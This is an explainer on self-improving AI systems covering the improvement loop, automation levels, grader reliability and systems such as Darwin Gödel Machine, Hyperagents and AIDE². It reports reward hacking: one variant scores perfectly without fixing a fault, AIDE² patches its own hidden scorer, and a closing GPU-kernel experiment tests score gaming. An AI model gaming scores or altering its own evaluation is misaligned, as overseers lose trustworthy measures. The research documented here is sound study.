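# Self-improving AI systems and the limits on their autonomy

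## What does it mean for an AI system to improve itself?

A self-improving AI system helps produce a better version of itself. Most such systems rely on large language models, which are programs that learn from huge amounts of text to produce new text, including computer code. A language model alone only returns an answer, but it becomes an agent when a surrounding program lets it run commands, read the results and try again. If the agent can edit software, it can also edit the software it runs on.

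For most of the history of AI, people carried out every step of development. *When AI builds itself*, a June 2026 essay from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, describes how this changed inside the company. Staff wrote code by hand until 2023, then copied short snippets from chatbots. From 2025 agents edited whole files, and by mid-2026 they ran code themselves and passed hours of work to other agents. In the last stage on the essay's timeline, which is undated and called "closing the loop", agents build and train new models.

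One prediction is that this stage will never run without people, because that would be unsafe. This could mean that no AI system can run the stage alone, that nobody should build one that does, or that developers will choose not to build one. Evidence for one of these claims often doesn't support the others, and all three depend on what counts as self-improvement.

*Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026), a survey of 1,250 papers, defines self-improvement as a system's participation in producing a better version of itself or of its outputs, where some evaluator determines what counts as better. The evaluator might be a set of software tests, a proof checker, another model's grade or a person's rating. This definition includes a chatbot that corrects its own draft, even though the correction doesn't change the chatbot. *A Survey on Self-Improving Test-Time Intelligence*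 (Niu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) separates methods that change a model's state during use from methods that only use more computing on the current answer, for instance by sampling several answers and picking one. The dispute over autonomy concerns lasting changes to the system, which this extra computing typically doesn't produce.

### The improvement loop

Lasting self-improvement runs in a cycle of six stages called the improvement loop: finding a weakness, proposing a change, building it, testing it, releasing it and watching the result. A small invented example illustrates each stage.

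A company runs a coding agent that fixes bugs for customers. Each job has a limit of thirty minutes, after which the surrounding program stops the agent and throws away its work. The agent searches the logs of its last 200 jobs and finds that 40 of them hit the limit, most with a fix nearly finished (finding a weakness). It suggests adding a time check rather than extending the limit. When five minutes remain, the program will insert a message that tells the model to save its best fix and finish (proposing a change). The agent then writes the check, which is a dozen lines long, into a copy of its own code (building).

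Next the old and new versions work through the same 100 jobs, none from the logs that prompted the change (testing). Jobs that hit the limit fall from 20 to 6. An agent that gave up after one minute would never hit the limit, so the test also counts correct fixes, which rise from 62 to 70. The new version then replaces the old one for customers (releasing). Over the following week few jobs run out of time, but one customer's large project has tests that take ten minutes, and there the agent now hands in fixes it has not tried out (watching the result). This new weakness starts the loop again.

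### What the system can change

The time check altered the agent's scaffold: the code, prompts, tools and memory around the model. Some papers call this the harness. Chen and colleagues point out that people can inspect and edit a scaffold from outside, and that the agent can edit it too, which makes this the most concrete way for an agent to rewrite itself. It is also the cheapest, since writing a dozen lines takes minutes and most of the expense is in the test runs. A reviewer can read the whole change, and an engineer can undo it by restoring the previous files.

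The company could have tried to fix the same fault by changing the model's weights, the numbers inside a trained model that determine how it responds. The agent would collect records of jobs that it finished with time to spare, and further training on those records would teach the model to pace itself. This training needs specialised chips and takes hours or days, sometimes longer. The company can undo it by reloading a saved copy of the old weights. But training changes a great many weights at once, and nobody can tell from comparing the old and new weights what else the model has learned. An engineer also can't remove one bad lesson and keep the rest, as they could with lines of code. The company therefore has to test much more than how the model handles time limits, including tasks that the training didn't cover.

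The largest change is a successor, a new model trained wholly or partly by an earlier one. Here the agent might design training tasks that have time limits from the start, or a model structure that runs faster. Training a leading model takes months and many millions of dollars, so developers don't train many full-size variants to compare them. They test ideas on small models, but the results do not always carry over to larger ones. In April 2026 Anthropic described a project in which Claude agents worked on the open safety problem of whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. The agents got strong results in the experiment, but Anthropic reports that these did not transfer cleanly to production-scale models.

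A successor model is also the hardest change to reverse. The company can return to the old model at any time, but by then the new one may have written code and training data that other systems use, and restoring the old model doesn't remove them.

### When self-improvement is recursive

Self-improvement is recursive when the improved system makes the next improvement. *Self-Improving Embodied Agents* (Dong, Xia and colleagues, 2026), a survey centred on robots, gives a strict version of this idea. Call the agent A₀ and the process that improves it Φ₀, which includes everything that forms and accepts changes, such as training routines and tests. In ordinary self-improvement, Φ₀ makes every change, turning A₀ into A₁ and then A₁ into A₂. In recursive self-improvement, the first cycle also produces a new process, Φ₁, which makes the next change.

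A new process is not necessarily a better one, so Dong and colleagues add a test. It keeps a frozen copy of Φ₀, has Φ₀ and Φ₁ each make the next improvement, and compares the results. The system has shown recursive self-improvement only if Φ₁ does better. Most of the work they review achieves ordinary self-improvement, and few systems make a recursive update.

The time check may or may not be a recursive improvement, depending on how the agent's faults are found. If a separate program looks for them, the check helps the agent fix more bugs but doesn't make it better at improving itself. If the agent looks for its own faults, and the check lets it finish analyses that the time limit used to cut off, the change is modestly recursive.

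Chen and colleagues instead distinguish mainly between bounded and open-ended self-improvement. It is bounded when a fixed, outside evaluator judges it, and open-ended when the system also modifies the criteria or machinery of improvement, "with no fixed external anchor". An agent that rewrote its whole improvement process but was always judged by the same outside evaluator could pass the test of Dong and colleagues and still count as bounded. That test concerns whether gains lead to further gains, which bears on how fast a system might improve. Chen and colleagues' distinction bears on whether anyone else still decides what counts as improvement.

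Companies use the term "recursive self-improvement" loosely. According to Fortune's *As AI companies get closer to 'recursive self-improvement'* (2026), an Associated Press report, some apply it whenever AI gives feedback that helps improve models, and others only when AI does this work fully autonomously. John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell University, told the reporters that a kind of recursive self-improvement has gone on for years, since people use one generation of models to write code for the next. Anthropic's essay reserves the term for a system that can design and develop its own successor with full autonomy, and adds that "we are not there yet". In the plain sense of the term, the improved system makes the next improvement, and a person may or may not have to approve it.

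### Automation levels and full autonomy

Measuring how much of the work people still do requires a separate scale. Epoch AI's _Toward an O*NET for AI R&D_ (2026), from a research group that tracks trends in AI, splits the work of a leading AI company into more than sixty tasks and rates each from 0 to 5. Anthropic adopted the scale in September 2026 with the labels AL0 to AL5, as the Chinese news site 凤凰网 reported in *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026). Epoch AI defines the levels as follows.

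| Level | Name | Who does what |
|---|---|---|
| AL0 | Not used | AI adds nothing |
| AL1 | Marginal | AI occasionally helps with lookups, brainstorming or polishing; the work itself does not change |
| AL2 | Assists | AI speeds up or improves parts of the task; a person mostly drives and reviews everything |
| AL3 | Collaborates | AI does large chunks under close direction; a person makes the decisions and joins the pieces |
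| AL4 | Leads | AI completes most of the task from a high-level request; a person supervises, corrects course and approves the output |
| AL5 | Autonomous | AI does the task end to end with little or no human involvement |

The ratings apply to tasks, so one system can have several. The bug-fixing agent might be rated AL5 for searching its logs and AL4 for writing the time check. Testing might be AL3, because an engineer picks the jobs and decides which scores count. Release would be AL0 if the company leaves that decision wholly to a person. Averaging these ratings would hide what matters most for oversight, which is which decisions a person still makes. Autonomy was also uneven in Anthropic's project on weak supervisors, where the agents designed every experiment but people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules.

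Epoch AI's researchers call their ratings "quite subjective", and even the top level, AL5, allows for some human involvement, since it is defined as "little or no" involvement. Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton University, raises a deeper problem with reading AL5 as the end of human involvement. Commenting on Anthropic's figures, he said that level 5 seems to mean autonomy on a single task, which is far from an AI building its own successor. He expects AI to take over whatever people can specify as a task, and people to keep doing the work between tasks, which is hard to formalise but still essential. One reply is that a longer list of tasks could capture much of that work. Epoch AI's list already includes some judgement calls, such as whether to scale up a particular training recipe. Narayanan's forecast holds only if something essential is always missing from the list,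 which no list can establish in advance.

Full autonomy is a stricter condition than AL5 on any one task. It requires the whole improvement loop, including release, to run without a person approving or directing any step. Chen and colleagues similarly classify systems by who validates changes. With a human in the loop, a person reviews each change. With a human on the loop, an automatic signal validates changes while people audit the outcomes and control deployment; nearly all the papers in their survey study such systems. In a closed loop, the system generates, validates and applies its own changes without human review. A person might still choose which weakness the system works on next, which full autonomy also excludes.

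Recursion and full autonomy can occur separately. A company could have each version of an agent build the next but require an engineer to approve each one, which would make the process recursive but not fully autonomous. Or it could run a fixed program that rewrites an agent's prompts every night and deploys them without human review. That loop is autonomous, but it isn't recursive because the program doing the rewriting never improves.

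A loop that could run without people may still have people in it. Cotra (2026), in *Six milestones for AI automation*, would call AI research fully automated if the leading company could fire all its technical staff and lose less than 25 percent of its rate of progress on relevant benchmarks, a threshold Cotra calls "pretty arbitrary". A company could pass that threshold and still require human approval for every release, or fall far short of it, remove the approval step anyway and progress slowly. Evidence that AI can do the work therefore shows that full autonomy is possible, but not that any developer will choose it.

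### From proof to testing

The mathematician I. J. Good set out the idea in 1965, before any system could attempt it. His *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* starts from a machine that far surpasses any person at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so this machine could design better ones. Good concluded that an "intelligence explosion" would "unquestionably" follow.

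Good's conclusion is stronger than his premises allow. Suppose the first redesign brings a gain g, and each later one brings r times the gain before it, where r is constant. If r is less than 1, the total gain never exceeds g/(1 − r). With r at one half, for example, endless redesigns add up to only twice the first gain. If r is 1 or more, the total grows without limit. Good's argument gives a reason to expect a loop but doesn't give a value for r. According to a book excerpt on Bookmate, Good also wrote that the machine is the last invention people need to make, provided that it is "docile enough" to tell them how to control it. People often leave out this condition when they quote the passage.

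In 2003 the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber described the Gödel machine, a design that uses logical proof to make each self-improvement safe. The machine contains a formal description of its own code, its surroundings and its goal, and it searches for proofs about them. It can rewrite any part of itself, including the part that searches, but only after proving that the rewrite will serve the goal better than continuing to search. As long as the description is correct, this requirement prevents harmful rewrites.

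The bug-fixing agent shows why nobody builds agents with this requirement. To prove that the time check helps, the agent would need exact premises about which jobs customers will send, how long their tests will run, and how a model with billions of weights will respond to a warning message. No one can write those premises down, and no one has a formal definition of a good bug fix that covers everything customers care about. A better theorem prover would speed up the search for proofs but would not supply the premises or the definition. The requirement would also rule out any useful change that lacked a proof, however well it worked.

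Later systems therefore try the change and measure what happens. Dong and colleagues list several, including the Darwin Gödel Machine, which takes its name from the Gödel machine but doesn't require a proof. Testing needs no theory of the model or its users, but it can't guarantee that a change is an improvement. Suppose the agent's score rose from 62 to 70 on the 100 test jobs because the new version fixed 14 bugs that the old one had missed, and missed 6 that the old one had fixed. If the time check made no difference, luck alone would produce a split at least that favourable about 6 times in 100. A system that tried fifty useless changes and kept each one that did at least this well would keep about three of them.

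More test jobs would shrink that error, but they would not reveal a problem that none of them contains, such as the customer whose tests take ten minutes. How far a system can improve itself therefore depends heavily on how good its evaluator is. Chen and colleagues rank evaluators from strongest to weakest, starting with formal proof checkers and ending with a model's own opinion of its work. They observe that the self-improvement researchers have demonstrated so far follows the same order.

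## How can a system find its own weaknesses?

The bug-fixing agent's fault was easy to find because the surrounding program recorded every job it stopped at thirty minutes. Many faults leave no such record. *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* (2026) points out that a traditional program raises an error where it fails, but an agent can fail silently and carry on to a wrong or unsafe result. The bug-fixing agent, for example, might submit a fix that runs and reads well but leaves the customer's bug in place. To repair such a failure, a system first needs some sign that it happened, which can come from a failed test, a log, a grader, a question the system writes for itself, or a user.

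### Failed tests

A failed test shows which input produced a wrong result, and an engineer can rerun it after a repair to check that the fault is gone. But tests cover only the cases that someone thought to include, and sometimes the expected answer is wrong. *From Small to Large* (2026), which compared twelve models on medical reasoning, found 107 questions that all twelve missed. On 94 of these, at least eight models gave the same answer. When the official answers were checked, 65 of the 107 were judged wrong, outdated or ambiguous. A system that treated all 107 as weaknesses would spend much of its effort learning to match bad answers.

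Developers can also miss a weakness because of how they count results. *Puzzling-Bench* (2026) allows models 600 seconds per call, and they run out of time most often on the puzzles they find hardest. Leaving those runs out therefore inflates the scores of slow models. In the bug-fixing agent's test, leaving them out would have made the new version, with its time check, look worse than the old one, even though it fixed more bugs in total. The old version fixed 62 of the 80 bugs on which it finished in time, or 78 percent, and the new version fixed 70 of 94, or 74 percent.

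### Logs of past runs

A test may show that a run failed without showing why. A model can look for the mistake in the run's log, which lists every step. *DeFA* (Deng, Zheng et al., 2026) describes a team of agents that had to count the films appearing in two rankings. One agent fetched the right table at step 12, but another overlooked a film in it at step 16, so the team answered five instead of six at step 19. The step to repair is 16, where the agent overlooked the film, even though the error becomes visible only in the final answer.

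Deng and colleagues tested three models on 184 logs of failed runs. When a model read the whole log at once, it identified the exact faulty step only 15 to 18 percent of the time. With the researchers' own method, in which the model maps which steps used which earlier results and then traces errors along the map, the figure rose to about 50 percent. On a second set of logs, where researchers had planted the errors, models that read the whole log at once found the faulty step 68 to 72 percent of the time, so tests with planted errors can overstate how well a model finds errors. No method identified the type of error more than 41 percent of the time. Still, feeding the diagnoses to a system that writes itself lessons from past runs raised its accuracy on later tasks by 6 to 15 percentage points.

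Stronger models are better at finding failures without special methods, but they are still unreliable. In *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (Zheng, Wu and colleagues, 2026), Claude Opus 5 found the failing step in 51 percent of short logs, which average nine steps, and in 36 percent of long ones, which average 29. It named the responsible agent in 82 percent of the long logs, so it often identified the right agent but missed the failing step. The figures for long logs are rough because that set appears to contain only 28 logs.

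Zheng and colleagues also studied the internal activity of smaller models. A simple classifier that read one model's activity located the failing step in 48 percent of short logs, while the model's own answers did so in at most 14 percent. The activity evidently contained some information that the model didn't use in its answers. However, the classifier had to learn from logs with the failing step already marked, and a system diagnosing a new kind of fault wouldn't have such logs.

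### A model as grader

In all of these log experiments, the researchers told the model that the run had failed. When no test can show whether a run failed, a model can grade its own result or another model's. Graders can assess qualities that are hard to test, such as whether an explanation is clear, but they also make mistakes, which the overall success rate can hide.

Suppose a system attempts 1,000 tasks and truly fails 200. Its grader catches 150 of the failures and wrongly flags 40 successes.

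| | Grader flags as failed | Grader passes | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truly failed | 150 | 50 | 200 |
| Truly succeeded | 40 | 760 | 800 |
| Total | 190 | 810 | 1,000 |

The grader flags 190 failures, which gives a measured success rate of 81 percent. This is close to the true rate of 80 percent only because the 40 false alarms nearly cancel the 50 missed failures. Those 50 are a quarter of all the real failures, and they never get repaired because the grader doesn't detect them.

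The problem gets worse as the system improves. Suppose it repairs all 150 failures it can detect, breaks nothing else, and runs the tasks again. If the grader still flags 5 percent of successes, it will report about 48 failures, all of them false alarms, while still passing the 50 tasks that really failed. Measured and true success will both be about 95 percent, but all further repair work will go into tasks the system already completes correctly.

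An outside check can expose failures that a grader misses. If a grader misses a quarter of failures and 50 of the 810 tasks it passed were failures, a person who examined 100 of those 810 at random would expect to find about six. A second grader that also misses a quarter of failures would miss only 12 or 13 of the 50 if its mistakes were independent of the first grader's, but all 50 if it made the same mistakes.

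A model that grades its own work is likely to miss errors that come from its own blind spots. Chen and colleagues report that self-grading during training can over-reward the mistakes a model is most confident about, which then become more common. They also describe an experiment in which models criticised their own work for ten rounds with no outside evidence. The amount they changed from round to round fell by 55 percent, and they mostly reworded what they had. A single outside check in the third round restored progress.

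### How well models judge their own work

Real graders can be much worse than the one in the example. In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026) had three models attempt 100 demanding coding tasks and then each estimate the chance that a finished solution was correct.

| Model | Average predicted success | True success |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 Codex | 73% | 35% |
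| Gemini 3 Pro | 77% | 22% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 61% | 27% |

A system could correct for overconfidence by subtracting a fixed amount from its ratings, as long as good solutions still got higher ratings than bad ones. But the models rated a randomly chosen success above a randomly chosen failure only 51 to 58 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for random guessing. Estimates made before any work began were slightly better, at 53 to 64 percent, though with 100 tasks that difference could be chance. Kaddour and colleagues suggest that a plausible-looking solution reassures the reviewer.

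Asking the models to look for bugs, rather than to confirm that the solution worked, reduced the share of failed solutions that they rated at least 70 percent likely to be correct from 72 percent to 45 percent. However, the GPT model just lowered its scores for good and bad solutions alike. Using several models does not easily fix the problem either. Before work began, all three agreed on whether a task would succeed in 87 percent of cases, but only 13 percent of those shared predictions were right. The experiment was limited in that the reviewers could only read the code, whereas an engineer would normally check it by running it.

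Some models get better at choosing which tasks to attempt after they experience failure. In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025) found that every model they tested was overconfident on 1,140 short coding tasks, although most could predict better than chance which tasks they would solve. They then offered models a series of nine jobs, chosen so that the model could do about half. The model earned a dollar for each success and lost a dollar for each failure. After seeing its results, Claude Sonnet 3.5 learned to turn down about half the jobs and made a profit, while GPT-4.1 kept accepting nearly as many as before and roughly broke even.

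Those models are now old, but overconfidence persists in newer ones. Suvarna, Desai and Elgohary (2026), in *Blind Spots*, compared GLM-5.2, a leading model with downloadable weights, with two small models on 100 command-line tasks. GLM-5.2 overestimated its success by 13 points and the small models by 22 and 38. They also showed each model 32 attempts by the small model Qwen3.5-9B at every task and asked it to pick one that worked. Random choice would succeed on 42 percent of tasks and perfect choice on 85 percent. Qwen3.5-9B reached 54 percent and GLM-5.2 reached 65. On one task from a harder set, Qwen3.5-9B had solved the problem once in 32 attempts but marked 31 of them as successes, while GLM-5.2 picked the one that worked. A stronger grader helps, but a company trying to improve its strongest model has no stronger model to use as the grader.

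A self-improving system also has to compare attempts at the same task to tell whether a new version beats the old one. *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (2026) suggests that this is harder than telling easy tasks from hard ones. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, a small agent's confidence scored 0.88 at separating tasks by difficulty but 0.65 at separating good from bad attempts at one task. Simply counting the steps taken scored 0.75.

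Graders do much better when they have a correct answer to compare with, but someone has to supply that answer. *Puzzling-Bench* gave its grading model reference answers, and swapping in graders from another model family changed each model's score by at most 1.6 points.

### Self-written questions and user corrections

A system can also write new tests for itself. It can produce thousands, aim them at a suspected weakness, and avoid questions that it may have seen in training. But a test can repeat the misunderstanding it should catch. If the bug-fixing agent wrongly assumes that a customer writes dates with the day first, it may base both the fix and the test on that assumption, and the test will pass. Chen and colleagues describe this as a known problem with model-written tests. They also report that systems trained to set their own problems tend to settle on a narrow range that earns reward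 and leave whole areas untested. The approach works best where a separate program can check the answers, as in formal proofs.

Users bring cases that neither the developers nor the system anticipated, such as the large project whose tests took ten minutes. Niu and colleagues list users among the outside sources of feedback for a system in use. But users can report only what they notice. A customer who accepts a fix without noticing its security hole won't report it, and a system that treats silence as approval will count that fix as a success. Some corrections also reflect a user's taste rather than an error.

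User complaints can lead to systematic tests. Google researchers built a benchmark of questions that are easy for people, starting from popular social media posts that showed elementary mistakes by new models (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026, *Humanity's First Exam*). They sorted these mistakes into separate skills, such as counting objects or reading colours, and wrote new questions for each skill.

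### What a high score can hide

The finished exam has 544 questions in 136 families, each with an original question and three close variants that change the wording, objects or layout. One question asks how many coffee mugs in the foreground of a picture have no steam rising from them. Kelly and colleagues tested 18 models. On a single try, the top five answered 96 to 98 percent of questions correctly. When a family counted only if the model got every variant right on all four tries, the same five averaged 85.8 percent, and the best reached 92.4 percent. *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions* (Faisal, 2026) identifies the best model as GPT-6.2 Astra.

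Some of this drop is expected, because a model has to get sixteen answers right instead of one. But if each answer had an independent 97 percent chance of being right, a model would get all sixteen right in only 61 percent of families. The actual figure is much higher, so the mistakes must cluster in certain families. This makes repair easier, because a cluster points to a particular weakness in a way that random mistakes don't. An ordinary benchmark, which asks each question once and reports an average, gives little sign of these clusters. A benchmark that gives credit for any success in four tries doesn't show them, because the top five models all scored 100 percent on that measure.

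Errors in visual perception accounted for 73 percent of wrong answers across the exam, and letting models reason for longer helped much less with perception than with text. This kind of weakness is especially hard for a model to find in itself, because a model that misreads a picture when answering may well misread it again when checking.

Kelly and colleagues kept an original question only if at least one of five models had got it wrong in four tries, so the exam overrepresents known weaknesses and doesn't measure how often models fail on easy questions in general. The visual weakness also shows up in *HumanSightBench* (2026), which found consistent failures on a set of 2,876 visual questions designed to be easy for people.

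### Should the agent manage its own learning?

People chose the skills, questions and scoring for Humanity's First Exam. Liu and van der Schaar (2025) argue in *Position* that self-improvement will stall if people always make such choices. They want agents to have "intrinsic metacognitive learning", the ability to assess and adapt their own way of learning. It has three parts: knowing their abilities and the available ways to learn, planning what to learn and how, and evaluating whether the plan worked.

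Liu and van der Schaar give two reasons why a fixed, human-designed procedure becomes a bottleneck. First, it may not transfer to new kinds of task. For example, training on solutions that reach a known correct answer suits mathematics but not fine motor skills. Second, the agent may outgrow it, for instance when its ability to produce solutions outpaces its ability to check them. Their best example is Voyager, an agent that plays the game Minecraft, chooses which skill to learn next and stores each skill as code. Voyager outperformed versions that followed a fixed curriculum, including one designed by an expert.

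Voyager's results support letting an agent choose what to learn, but the game gave it reliable feedback on whether it had made an item. Its method of learning also stayed fixed, so it didn't test the more ambitious part of the proposal. Liu and van der Schaar acknowledge that their hypothesis still needs systematic study.

Later evidence for their view is mixed. A survey by Chen and colleagues supports it with examples of company training programmes that kept improving a model's behaviour but learned nothing about how to run the next round of training. Against it, the survey reports a benchmark on which procedures written by people raised agents' success rates by 16.2 points, while those written by models brought no measurable gain. The log-reading results also count against it, since a procedure designed by Deng and colleagues roughly tripled the models' accuracy at finding the faulty step.

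Human-designed procedures can limit progress, but the more common bottleneck in this evidence is a lack of reliable information about failure. An agent with the grader from the 1,000-task example could redesign its whole learning process and still not detect the 50 missed failures without an outside check. A direct test of the bottleneck claim would keep the model, tasks and outside grader the same and vary only whether people or the agent chose the learning procedure.

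Liu and van der Schaar favour sharing control between people and the agent. They warn that an agent in sole charge of its learning could get stuck in unproductive loops or drift away from human values. In one version of shared control, people set the goals and limits, and the agent manages its learning within them. Liu and van der Schaar would also confine trial-and-error learning to closed test environments until developers can monitor it continuously and step in.

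## How does a system build and test a better version of itself?

An agent that knows where it fails still has to find a fix, and most published systems do this by trial and error. They write many variants of their own code, score each one on a set of tasks and build on those that do well. They differ mainly in how much of themselves they can edit and in where the scores come from.

### An archive of agents

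Much of this work starts from the coding agent in *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025), which edits its own code. The agent begins with two simple tools, one that runs commands and one that views or overwrites whole files. The underlying model's weights stay fixed, so only the scaffold changes. In each round, a separate model reads the log of a task that the agent failed and proposes one general improvement, which the agent writes into a copy of its code. The copy then tries ten coding tasks, and moves on to a larger set if it does well enough. Every copy that can still edit code joins an archive, even if it scored worse than its parent. On one benchmark, about half the copies could still edit code.

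The system does not always build on its best agent. If an agent solves a share α of its tasks and already has n working children, its chance of becoming the next parent is proportional to

1 / (1 + e^(−10(α − 0.5))) × 1 / (1 + n)

The first factor gives more weight to agents with high scores, and the second gives more weight to agents that the system has rarely tried to improve. An agent that solves 50 percent of its tasks and has four children gets a weight of 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.10. One that solves 40 percent and has no children gets 0.27 × 1 = 0.27, so the system is more than twice as likely to pick it. A change that lowers the score at first can therefore still lead to a better agent later. The line of agents that led to the best one included two such dips.

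After 80 rounds and about two weeks, the share of tasks the agent solved on SWE-bench, a set of real problems from open-source Python projects, had risen from 20 to 50 percent. In a separate run on Polyglot, a set of programming exercises in several languages, the share rose from 14.2 to 30.7 percent. Many of the changes were ones an engineer might have made. For instance, the agent learned to view and replace particular lines instead of whole files, and to make several attempts at a task and have another model pick the best.

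Zhang and colleagues also removed parts of the system to see which ones mattered. The Polyglot scores in this comparison come from 50 tasks rather than the full benchmark.

| Version | SWE-bench | Polyglot (50 tasks) |
|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | 20.0% | 14.0% |
| Full system | 50.0% | 38.0% |
| Always builds on the best agent so far | 39.7% | 30.0% |
| Starting agent writes every change | 39.0% | 28.0% |
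| No archive, always builds on the latest agent | 23.0% | 14.0% |

Comparing the full system with a version in which the starting agent writes every change comes close to the test for recursive self-improvement that Dong and colleagues proposed, because it compares an improver that gets better with a frozen one. The full system finished 10 or 11 points ahead. Three runs of the full system on Polyglot averaged 40.7 percent with a standard deviation of 2.3 points, so the gap there is larger than the usual variation between runs. In a side experiment on a different fault, however, one variant earned a perfect score without fixing the fault.

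### Making the improver editable

The Darwin Gödel Machine could not change the step that proposed improvements, because people had written fixed instructions for that step. It also relied on its tasks requiring the same skill as self-improvement. An agent that gets better at fixing other people's code gets better at fixing its own, but getting better at reviewing research papers doesn't help it do that. *Hyperagents* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) addressed both problems by combining the part that does the tasks and the part that rewrites the code into a single program that the agent can edit in full.

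The researchers tried this on two tasks at once, predicting whether a conference had accepted a paper and writing the reward formula that trains a simulated four-legged robot. Accuracy on unseen papers rose from 0 to 71 percent, and the robot score rose from 0.060 to 0.372. The starting agent scored 0 on the papers only because it did not give its answers in the required format, so part of the gain came from learning that format.

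A fairer comparison is with a Darwin Gödel Machine whose instructions the researchers had rewritten by hand for each job. It reached 59 percent and 0.348, and its differences from the new system were not statistically significant. On Polyglot, the new system reached 26.7 percent and the original Darwin Gödel Machine reached 30.7 percent. Making the improver editable therefore produced agents about as good as hand-written instructions did, without anyone having to write new ones for each job.

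The researchers then moved the evolved improvers to a new task, grading solutions to Olympiad-level mathematics problems. Each improver's code was frozen, and it had 50 attempts to produce a good grading agent. The best agents typically graded 63 percent of solutions correctly, while the best from the starting improver typically graded none correctly. When the researchers moved only the improving part of the program, the score was 62 percent, and when they moved only the task-solving part, it was 10 percent. The evolved improvers had written themselves tools for tracking scores across versions and a memory for storing lessons. One entry recorded that a recent change had made the paper reviewer accept 94 percent of submissions, and the next described a stricter prompt to correct this.

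This is good evidence that a system can become better at improving agents, but the starting improver was very weak. When the whole system ran for 200 rounds on mathematics grading, a transferred improver sped up early progress, but the final scores of 64 percent with it and 61 percent from scratch were not significantly different statistically. People still controlled the model, the tasks, the scoring and the rule for choosing parents in the main experiments.

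### AIDE²: eight days of rewriting a research agent

Reviewing papers and fixing bugs are only small parts of AI development. In *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents*, Srikanth, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tested AIDE², a system from the company Weco AI, on work closer to AI research. AIDE² has two loops, one inside the other.

In the inner loop, a research agent receives a working program and a score to raise. For example, the program might train a predictive model, and the score might be that model's accuracy. The agent writes a new version, runs it, reads the score and decides which version to edit next. It continues until it has spent a fixed dollar budget on its own model calls and on running its programs, then submits one version.

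In the outer loop, a second agent rewrites the research agent's code. It can change how the research agent picks a version to edit, what it remembers and how it chooses the version to hand in. Each rewritten agent then works through the same tasks, which come from three families: training machine-learning models, solving contest-style optimisation puzzles and improving the scaffolds of other agents. Its grade is

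g(a) = (r₁ + r₂ + … + r_T) / T

where T is the number of tasks and each r is the score of the solution that agent a handed in for one task, measured on hidden data. Each task runs several times, and r is the average. With invented numbers, an agent might see scores of 0.90, 0.80 and 0.85 on three tasks while its solutions score 0.70, 0.78 and 0.80 on the hidden data. Its grade is then 0.76, not the 0.85 that the visible scores suggest. A rewritten agent replaces the current best only if its grade is higher.

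The hidden scores stop the research agent from tuning its solutions directly to the test used to judge it. They mattered in practice, because about a quarter of the working rewrites that the system rejected had beaten the current best agent on the visible scores. The fixed budget stops a rewritten agent from winning just by spending more money.

Over eight days the outer loop proposed 99 rewrites and accepted seven, at steps 2, 6, 28, 39, 47, 63 and 85. The grade rose from 0.703 to 0.778. A research agent that Weco's engineers had developed over two years scored 0.749 on the same tasks. Two further runs accepted two and four rewrites, so the loop found improvements in all three runs, though the number varied a lot.

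The starting agent always edited its best solution so far, so on one task nearly everything it tried descended from a single early draft. The final agent divides its effort among five styles of solution, ranging from conservative edits to aggressive rewrites, and every five steps it tries to improve the best solution in a different style. The starting agent also put its entire history into most prompts. The final agent uses a short summary instead. This made prompts 7 to 50 times smaller by the end of a run, depending on the benchmark, and left money for more attempts. If at least 15 percent of its attempts crash, the final agent also adds recent error messages to the prompt.

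One added rule, meant to stop the agent from picking a solution that scored well by luck, did not change its choice in any of the later test runs. Srikanth and colleagues admit that the final agent is hard to interpret and that some of its parts may do nothing.

The final agent also includes a patch that stops one task's hidden scoring program from crashing whenever a single test case fails. The patch is sensible, but it can raise an agent's score without making the agent better at research, so it may account for part of the rise to 0.778. It also means that code under the system's control could affect how the system was scored.

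### Tests outside the run

Srikanth and colleagues therefore also tested the agents on four benchmarks that were not used to choose them. ALE-Bench contains optimisation problems from programming contests, MLE-Bench contains machine-learning competitions, and FML-Bench contains research tasks in existing codebases. In the fourth, based on WeatherBench 2, the agent has to improve a physics-based weather model, a task unlike any of the original ones. The figure after each ± is the standard error, and higher scores are better.

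| Agent | ALE-Bench | MLE-Bench | FML-Bench | WeatherBench 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | 1536 ± 33 | 0.678 ± 0.006 | 15.0 ± 0.9 | 0.262 ± 0.205 |
| Agent from step 47 | 1713 ± 26 | 0.730 ± 0.005 | 19.7 ± 1.2 | 0.798 ± 0.003 |
| Agent from step 85 | 1790 ± 9 | 0.722 ± 0.011 | 19.9 ± 1.1 | 0.793 ± 0.005 |
| Human-built agent | 1511 ± 35 | 0.708 ± 0.007 | 19.6 ± 1.0 | 0.404 ± 0.193 |

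The final agent beat the starting agent on all four tests. It also clearly beat the human-built agent on ALE-Bench, but its leads on MLE-Bench and FML-Bench were roughly within the measurement error. On the weather task, it found a very good solution in all three runs, while the human-built agent did so in at most one. That is impressive for an unfamiliar field, but it is only one task. The agent from step 47 did about as well as the final one on everything except ALE-Bench, so the last two accepted rewrites brought little general benefit.

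A better scaffold can matter more than a better model. With a larger budget on ALE-Bench, the final agent running on the cheap model Gemini 3 Flash scored 1858, while the starting agent running on the much more expensive Claude Fable 5 scored 1796. On MLE-Bench, however, the new scaffold made no measurable difference to Fable 5's performance.

A loop that selects for high scores might produce agents that are better at reward hacking, or raising the measured score without doing what the score was meant to measure. To test this, the researchers asked agents to speed up GPU kernels, the small programs that do the arithmetic on AI chips. The agents saw only how fast each kernel ran in isolation. The researchers then ran the kernels in real training programs and counted a case as reward hacking if a kernel that had looked faster crashed or lost more than half of its apparent speed-up.

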